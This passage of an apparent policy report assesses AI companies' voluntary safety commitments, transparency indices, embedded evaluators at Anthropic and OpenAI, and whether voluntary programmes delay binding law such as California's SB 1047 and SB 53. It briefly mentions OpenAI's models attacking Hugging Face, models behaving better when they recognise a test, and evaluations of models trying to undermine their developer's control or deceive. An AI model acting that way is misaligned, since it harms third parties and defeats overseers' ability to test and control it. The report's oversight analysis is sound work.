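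### What a zero means, and what a high score means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so the company may have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. IBM sells security services to other companies but did not clearly state that it used the same protections when training its own models, so it scored zero on weight security. Apple described red-teaming its models but not the kinds of risk the red team looked for, and got no point for that either.

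Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of how they guard their model weights, because those details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues replied that the commitments were prominent public promises, that companies controlled their own scores by choosing what to publish, and that each indicator on weight security had been met by at least one company without apparent damage. This is a fair defence of the scoring as a measure of openness. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public cannot check the promise on weight security, but much weaker evidence that companies broke it.

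A high score does not show that the commitment caused the conduct. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any company selling a model would do anyway. Each also got a point for belonging to the same government consortium. The companies that signed first averaged 69% and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

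To isolate the effect of signing, a researcher would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Nobody has published such a comparison. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet each part and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. They praised a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken, but they did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had met them.

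### A survey of almost 3,000 companies

The White House scores cover a few technology companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banks to utilities. Many of these companies use AI that somebody else built. The report presents the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, which collects information for investors and the companies themselves.

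A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire. It was told to answer only where the text was explicit. If a document was unclear or incomplete, the answer was recorded as "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

Of these companies, 43.7% published an AI strategy or guidelines, and 40% reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of the AI models they use. About 72% reported no impact assessment of any kind. Of the 836 companies that did report one, only 28.7% reported a policy on human oversight. A company ought to have both, since an assessment identifies what could go wrong and an oversight policy sets out who can step in when it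 does.

This is roughly what the theory of decoupling predicts. An AI strategy is easy to publish and makes a company look modern to investors, while a register of models is tedious work that few outsiders will ask about. A less damning explanation is that many companies have no reason to publish an internal policy on who checks the software, and a firm that uses AI only to sort invoices may have little need for a separate AI policy.

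The survey also does not measure what staff do in practice. Someone at a company with an oversight policy may approve every output without reading it, and staff may be careful even where there is no written policy. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO themselves advise investors to look beyond the existence of a strategy for evidence of how companies approve, monitor, correct and withdraw models.

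### Transparency and safety indices

Two regular indices focus on the companies that develop the most capable models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The White House scoring borrowed its method, and one researcher, Rishi Bommasani, worked on both. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the index's December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not mean every developer became more secretive.

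IBM scored 95 in that edition, far above every other company, but had scored only 53% on the White House commitments. The two assessments differ in their dates and questions, but the contrast suggests that a company can be very open about how it built a model and still publish little evidence that it kept a particular promise.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts uses evidence, including answers to a questionnaire, to grade each company. The December 2025 edition covered 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful future systems.

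A panel can grade a frank and worrying report above a smooth and empty one, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot do. But readers have to trust the panel's judgement, and a company that thinks the Institute exaggerates a danger will not accept a low grade for failing to plan for it. After an earlier edition in 2025, Google DeepMind objected that such reports did not take account of all its safety work. A panel cannot credit work that a company does not disclose, so Google DeepMind could solve much of this problem by publishing more.

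Indices may influence conduct even if they measure it poorly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen drew on internal documents and interviews with people at companies and campaign groups, and found that the index gave campaigners simple, newsworthy information. This matters because outside pressure did much to strengthen security and privacy programmes.

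### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 two developers began to let outsiders look much more closely. Until then, outside evaluators had often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such tests miss. A dangerous model can do damage long before customers get it, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened much earlier in development than these tests do. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can find a gap in that monitoring by questioning the model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

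METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised ongoing, "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, whose job would be to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

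#### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable for decisions whose details it cannot safely publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

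METR's first large assessment under these terms estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and other matters, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

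The work also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic had said in a public risk report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

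In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company felt. A public index would have given Anthropic full credit for publishing a risk report, and no scorer could have found what the statement left out. Outsiders need reviews like METR's because, under a frontier safety framework, the company normally decides alone whether a model has crossed a threshold.

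However, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot repeat the analysis.

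SE Gyges had argued before the assessment that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff, its access depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and the two organisations were too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit. In later reports, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's wording and its judgement about a threshold, which is some evidence against Gyges's argument. But METR still lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because Anthropic could end its access.

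#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations taking part. Each has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

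The projects are narrow in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and the use of models inside the company. Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

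Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees from reporting problems with a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act without compulsion, but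 agreed that this was not the access Altman had promised.

| | Public index | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The researchers choose the questions | Access similar to an employee's | Agreed with OpenAI for each project |
| Evidence | Mostly what companies publish | Internal tools and data, private reports, interviews | Selected models, training processes and tests; limited contact with staff |
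| What the company can withhold | Anything it prefers not to publish | Non-public details, by redaction, which METR can disclose | Confidential details, by redaction; it can also ask for a delay |
| Can other researchers repeat the work? | Largely | No | No |

These assessors can observe conduct, which indices rarely measure, but the announced projects concern severe risks from frontier models. None would show how often Microsoft's reviewers stop a hiring tool, or whether a Google team released a product after it failed a fairness test. Indices and embedded assessors also have different strengths, so neither can replace the other. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

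### What companies could publish

Most of the disagreement about responsible AI programmes concerns decisions that companies already record. Figures on those decisions would help, but a single figure can mislead. Suppose reviewers at one company refuse 5 products out of 100, reviewers at another refuse 20 out of 100, and every refused product was unsafe. The second company looks stricter, but if 6 of the first company's products were unsafe when they arrived for review and 60 of the second's were, the first company's reviewers caught five-sixths of the unsafe products and the second's caught a third. The first company's low refusal rate could even mean that its developers had learned to avoid the problems.

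Companies should therefore publish several figures together. An embedded assessor could check them against internal records without naming a customer or describing an unreleased product. Beyond the questions about an office's power, these disclosures would do most to separate the rival views:

1. The outcomes of internal reviews, meaning how many products reviewers approved unchanged, altered, delayed or refused, with light checks and full reviews counted separately. If reviewers almost never impose an expensive change, the critics are probably right about that company.
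2. The number of times a senior manager overruled a reviewer or allowed a release that missed a required standard. Frequent exceptions would suggest that the office has little power when it matters.
3. Test results for the first version that each team submits, as well as for the version it releases, to show whether developers' own habits are changing.
4. Serious incidents after release, with a note of whether the review had identified the problem and what the company did about it. This would connect the reviews to actual harm.
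5. A dated record of every change to a commitment, with the old wording, the reason and any pending decision that the old wording would have blocked. Readers could then see whether a company tends to loosen its promises just before they become expensive.

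## Do voluntary programmes delay or replace binding law?

Legislators see roughly what other outsiders see: a company's principles, its offices, its reports and perhaps its score in an index. If these persuade them that the company has the risks under control, they may put off a binding law or settle for a weaker one. This is regulatory pre-emption by self-regulation, meaning voluntary action that makes a binding law less likely or weaker. (American lawyers also say "pre-emption" when a federal law displaces state laws. "Override" is a clearer word for that.)

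People who accuse AI companies of pre-emption usually claim that companies intend their programmes to hold off law, that the programmes in fact make law less likely or weaker, and that the public is worse off as a result.

Whether companies meant their voluntary programmes to prevent a law, whether the programmes did prevent it, and whether people were worse off as a result are separate questions. Suppose the makers of hiring software all adopt fairness reviews while a state is considering a bill that would require independent audits. An internal memo might prove that they hoped to defeat the bill, but the bill might pass anyway, or fail because its sponsor lost an election. If legislators did drop the bill because of the reviews, job applicants could still be better off, provided the reviews caught more discrimination than the audits would have. To show that programmes prevented a law, a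 researcher therefore has to work out what would have happened without them. To show that this left people worse off, the researcher also needs evidence about harm.

### How a programme can head off a law

The best-known account of how voluntary action can prevent binding law comes from environmental economics. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares consumers who want a law to a business deciding whether to enter a market. Like entering a market, campaigning for a law takes money and effort, because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. They will do so only if the law's benefits would outweigh that burden. If a company reduces some of its pollution in advance, a law has less left to improve, and the campaign may no longer seem worthwhile.

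An example with invented numbers shows when a voluntary programme can save a company money by making a law less likely. The law would cost the company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing. The programme would cost 10 and cut that chance to 30%. The law would prevent harm worth 120, while the programme alone would prevent 15. For simplicity, the programme prevents no additional harm once the law is in force.

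| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 50% | 30% |
| Company's expected cost | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40 |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.5 × 120 = 60 | 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 15 = 46.5 |

The company gains 10, so the programme is a good investment even if no manager cares about the harm. The public loses 13.5, and would come out ahead only if the programme prevented a little over 34 on its own, more than twice what it does here. If the company's costs also count as a loss to society, the expected net benefit falls only from 10 to 6.5, and the programme would break even if it prevented 20.

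The company's calculation leaves out the harm the programme prevents, so if two programmes would reassure legislators equally well, the company does best with the cheaper one. Pre-emption can also work by weakening a law. If the chance of passage stayed at 50% but legislators weakened the law so that it prevented only 80, expected harm prevented would be 47.5, almost as bad as in the original case.

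Maxwell and colleagues' model is more hopeful than this example. In it, consumers could campaign but choose not to because the company has already given them enough, so they lose nothing. But this holds only if consumers know what the company's efforts achieve and have a realistic chance of campaigning. A woman whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually meets neither condition.

Maxwell and colleagues also used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat grew. This suggests that the prospect of law can lead companies to make real changes, but it does not show that the cuts prevented any law. A visible industry programme does not necessarily bring such cuts either, since members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other chemical companies.

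### Experiments on people who want regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how three groups that press for environmental rules respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the Audubon conservation society. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined.

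These experiments are probably the best evidence that voluntary programmes can reduce the demand for law. The experimenter decides who hears about a programme, so other differences between places with and without programmes can't explain the result. The officials' responses matter most because officials are closest to the decision. But participants don't face the pressure a legislator faces in the month before a vote, when campaigners criticise the programme and lobbyists defend it. A small change in what an official wants might disappear under that pressure, or it might decide a close vote.

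Another pair of studies points partly the other way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* examined public support for laws that would require practices some companies had already adopted voluntarily, such as selling cage-free eggs. It found that announcing a change in company practice could increase support for a law, though the effect depended on people's politics. When a large company changes its practices, people may infer that the problem is being handled, or that it is real and the remedy is affordable.

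Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on responsible AI programmes, and surveys about AI offer only fairly weak correlations. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulating AI. Respondents on average preferred government authority to private authority, although those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in companies was no longer significantly linked to support for stronger rules after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. If responsible AI programmes do reduce public support for regulation, they may do so by making AI seem less dangerous.

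American public support for AI regulation has hardly changed. In a poll by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 79% wanted AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. This suggests that voluntary programmes haven't greatly reduced public demand for binding rules. They may still have reduced it slightly, since support might have risen without them. The poll also doesn't show whether the programmes have influenced legislators.

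### SB 1047

The clearest record of how AI companies use their programmes in lobbying comes from California. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about the bill on 21 August, and they used voluntary commitments in opposite ways.

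OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly on the grounds that the federal government should handle risks to national security, such as chemical and biological weapons. As evidence that Washington was already acting, it cited an executive order, several bills in Congress and the voluntary White House commitments, which it said had "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI described the bills it had endorsed as supporting a federal safety institute, widening access to research resources and strengthening the AI workforce, none of which would have put a safety duty on the company.

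Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks. But it never argued that the safety protocols would be too hard to write. It also accepted that states could regulate other subjects, including bias in hiring. The federal alternative proved fragile, because President Trump revoked the executive order five months later.

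Trade associations relied on the commitments more openly. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups urged legislators to vote against SB 1047 and said that many of their members had signed the White House commitments because they wanted a national approach. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill on similar grounds. The coalition said it might support an executive order or a different bill the following year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts, though at the time those efforts put few binding duties on developers. Some of these groups thus used the White House commitments to argue against regulation, even though the commitments were only meant to last until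 regulation arrived.

Meta made a different argument against the bill. It complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and would burden developers who share their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A company without a responsible AI programme could make the same complaint.

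Anthropic (2024) treated its own programme as a reason to legislate. It noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had policies much like the protocols the bill required, while some other companies had vague policies or none. It said that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could check these claims. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

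Anthropic supported a particular kind of law, under which companies must have a safety plan but decide for themselves what it contains, with liability to encourage them to make it good. It had objected to a proposed state agency that would issue detailed guidance, and to the state acting against a company before any harm had occurred. The legislature removed the agency and narrowed the state's powers to act before harm. Anthropic judged the result to be about halfway between the original bill and its own suggestions. If a voluntary programme gives a company standing as an expert, it may help the company change a bill's contents rather than defeat the bill. But Anthropic employs engineers who know the subject, so legislators would probably have listened to it anyway.

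Supporters of the bill also cited the White House commitments. They said that the large developers had already agreed to test for these dangers, so a law would only require them to do what they had promised. Because both sides cited the commitments, it is hard to tell whether this made the legislature more or less likely to pass the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it selected models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had told Wiener that the science of AI safety was immature, that the necessary standards were missing and that the bill could harm the state's economy. She and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress had also written to Newsom, according to a later letter from the House Science Committee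 Democrats. None of these objections depends on believing that companies were already behaving well. The industry letters mentioned the commitments, which is decent evidence that trade groups expected them to help, but poor evidence that the commitments caused the veto.

Senator Wiener said in a statement that the veto left the public relying on promises that were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He also complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology.

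### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener then introduced a new bill, SB 53, which the state senate passed by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). When Senator Wiener's office announced the bill, it said that the bill "codifies" the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is close to the reverse of pre-emption, because legislators could present the legal requirements as modest when companies had already promised to do the same things.

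Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI again asked for national consistency. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* proposed that California treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which were voluntary. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a company shouldn't have to prove the same thing three times. But if California had agreed, a voluntary arrangement would in effect have replaced a state duty, and the state would have had little to enforce if the arrangement turned out to be weak.

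A year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, which required less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The voluntary commitments may have helped to cause the veto, in which case they delayed binding law by about a year. The public record is also consistent with the possibility that they had no part in the veto but made SB 53 easier to pass, and so brought binding law closer.

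### Microsoft and facial recognition in Washington State

A company can also shape a law by calling for one. In December 2018 Microsoft announced six principles for its work on facial recognition and called on governments to regulate it. In March 2020 its home state of Washington passed a law on how public agencies may use the technology. Microsoft supported the bill, and its president, Brad Smith, publicly welcomed the law. The bill's main sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. The law had much in common with the company's principles, including testing for bias, human review of important decisions and limits on continuous surveillance.

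The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium instead. Critics like Ochigame see Microsoft's support for the law as the typical strategy, in which a company facing a possible ban offers rules it can accept. The law did let agencies keep buying the technology. But without Microsoft's support, the legislature might have passed no law at all rather than a moratorium, since it had failed to pass a facial recognition law the year before. The state law also left room for stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

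Microsoft's position also restricted its own sales. In June 2020 it said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing the technology. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had no reason to make those sales depend on a law.

### The push to override state laws

Most of the binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from states, so the industry now focuses on whether Congress will override them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies which worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI was openly offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for fewer binding rules. It argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in competition with China, which is a reasonable argument even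 though OpenAI would benefit from the relief.

Congress has so far been hard to persuade to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning states could no longer add stronger protections. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) polled voters three times in 2025 and found overwhelming opposition to override in both parties.

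Anthropic took a middle position that month, telling Congress not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic's standard for "rigorous" became clearer in October.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it reflected proposals the company had been making openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the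 model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July after releasing their own draft. Evaluators would need a licence under FRONTIER but could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users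 and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. Hashim warned that the bill could prevent better regulation for years. He also found some improvements over FRONTIER in the bill's rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

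Anthropic's reasons may have had little to do with avoiding regulation in general. The government had designated it a supply-chain risk and used export controls to make it withdraw models, so the company had reason to fear officials with wide discretion. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought it was more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everybody. But the draft's requirement for a court order protects a developer equally from arbitrary orders and well-founded ones.

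In this episode, a company tried to shape binding law rather than use a voluntary programme to avoid it. The programme may still have mattered indirectly. Hashim describes a long-standing theory at Anthropic that being a leading developer earns it a place in Washington policy discussions, where it can argue for safety. A reputation for caution would make congressional offices more willing to consider a bill from that company. But the same reputation seems to have made the reaction worse. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not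 precise enough".

### Laws that passed, and laws that stalled anyway

Defenders of the programmes answer the claim that they block law by pointing to laws that have passed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, all after the large developers had built their programmes. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google, Microsoft and others had pressed the EU to regulate the companies that build products on general-purpose models rather than the companies that make the models. The final Act nonetheless put duties on both.

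This reply refutes the claim that programmes prevent binding law, but not the weaker claim that they make it less likely. In the worked example, the law still passes three times in ten even though the company's programme succeeds completely. Critics can also answer that the laws that pass may be weaker than they would have been without the programmes, and showing that they passed does not refute this.

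Another reply is that legislatures stall for many other reasons. Californian Democrats worried about the state's economy. Members of Congress disagree about competition with China and about states' rights. Congress also struggles to pass technology laws on subjects where companies have promised little.

Voluntary programmes may also be a result of the absence of binding law rather than its cause. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that a government may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a binding measure impossible. The agreements are then a weak substitute for a law that would not have passed anyway. This fits the White House commitments quite well, since the administration could not expect an AI law from a divided Congress and asked companies for promises instead. Wang and colleagues observe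 that much of the world's AI policy takes this form, with governments recommending voluntary steps to the largest developers, as Canada and the G7 countries have also done. Where political opposition explains both the promises and the lack of laws, an observer could easily conclude that the promises had displaced the laws.

### Whether the public loses

Even a programme that blocked a law would harm the public only if the law would have done more good, and in some economic models it might not. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) found that companies facing an active regulator regulate themselves to pre-empt it, which saves the cost of administering rules but leads to delays. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much damage accumulates in the meantime. Waiting two years for a better rule may be acceptable for a recommendation system that irritates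 its users, but probably not for a model that could help someone release a pathogen.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modelled a race between developers. Punishing every risky choice sometimes produced worse results for society, because some risks were worth taking. Developers did better when they could choose whether to make a binding safety commitment and faced penalties for breaking it. This result supports voluntary commitments in principle, but it depends on the penalties, and most responsible AI programmes have no comparable sanction.

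A weak law can also be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that makes a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules for the second company alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable rules for both can make it safer and better than it would be without regulation. If the real industry works this way, the arrangement that Google and Microsoft wanted from the EU could have been harmful even though it was binding, and pre-emption would do more harm by weakening laws than by preventing them.

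Some writers doubt that government would do better. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, could use the regulator to protect themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty legislators may create agencies that the largest technology companies come to dominate, since those companies know far more about the technology than any official. Both dangers are serious, but the second also applies to voluntary programmes, since companies that can influence a regulator with legal powers can presumably influence a scheme they run themselves.

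Nobody can currently put real numbers for AI into the worked example, because there is no good estimate of the harm that SB 1047 would have prevented, or of the harm that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes prevent without a law. The claim that the public loses is therefore the least supported of the three. Theory supports no more than the conclusion in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that self-regulation can benefit the public by being cheaper to run, but that the gains may be smaller than those from government regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

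### What would show a causal effect

Comparing the number of programmes and laws would be a misleading way to test whether programmes prevent legislation. Companies build programmes when they feel threatened by regulation, so programmes will be most common where laws are most likely, and a simple comparison could suggest that programmes encourage laws even if they prevent them. But governments also ask for voluntary promises when they have no hope of passing a law, which would make programmes appear to have blocked laws that would not have passed anyway.

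To measure how voluntary programmes affect support for binding law, researchers could ask several hundred state legislators and their staff to assess a realistic bill on, say, audits of hiring software. A random half would first read an accurate description of the industry's fairness reviews. Some of this half would also learn that outsiders had checked the reviews, and others that only a few companies carried them out, since Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that full participation matters. If support for the bill fell by the same amount whether or not participants were told of outside checks, they would be responding to appearances, as critics fear. If support fell only among those told of the checks, the reassurance would have at least some basis.

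To learn whether voluntary programmes affect actual laws, researchers need programmes that companies started for some reason other than the law in question. European rules may provide them. If the AI Act leads a company to review its hiring tools everywhere, American legislators see a programme that nobody designed to influence them. Researchers could then compare how often state bills on hiring tools pass with how often bills pass on uses of AI that the European rules don't cover. If the hiring bills became less likely to pass relative to the others, that would suggest pre-emption. The comparison would be imperfect because American legislators might also copy the European law, which would hide some of the effect.

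Single cases can help show whether voluntary programmes affect legislation, if the records are good enough. For SB 1047, useful records would include the successive drafts, the governor's internal advice and interviews with people who changed their minds. A memo advising a veto because developers had already promised to test their models would be strong evidence of an effect. If the advice never mentioned those promises, that would be evidence against an effect, even if lobbyists had often raised them. The best evidence of what the companies intended is in their own budget requests and strategy papers, where someone had to explain what a responsible AI programme was for.

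## What happens when the law builds on companies' own programmes?

Legislators can also make a company's own programme compulsory, so that it is no longer an alternative to law. California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to write and follow their own rules for managing severe risks. A company that ignores its rules now faces legal risk, but it still writes much of what it has to obey.

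### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", much like the safety frameworks that developers had already adopted. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but added that some developers were not reporting enough to protect the public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

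The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

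The law also lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company may also be able to keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

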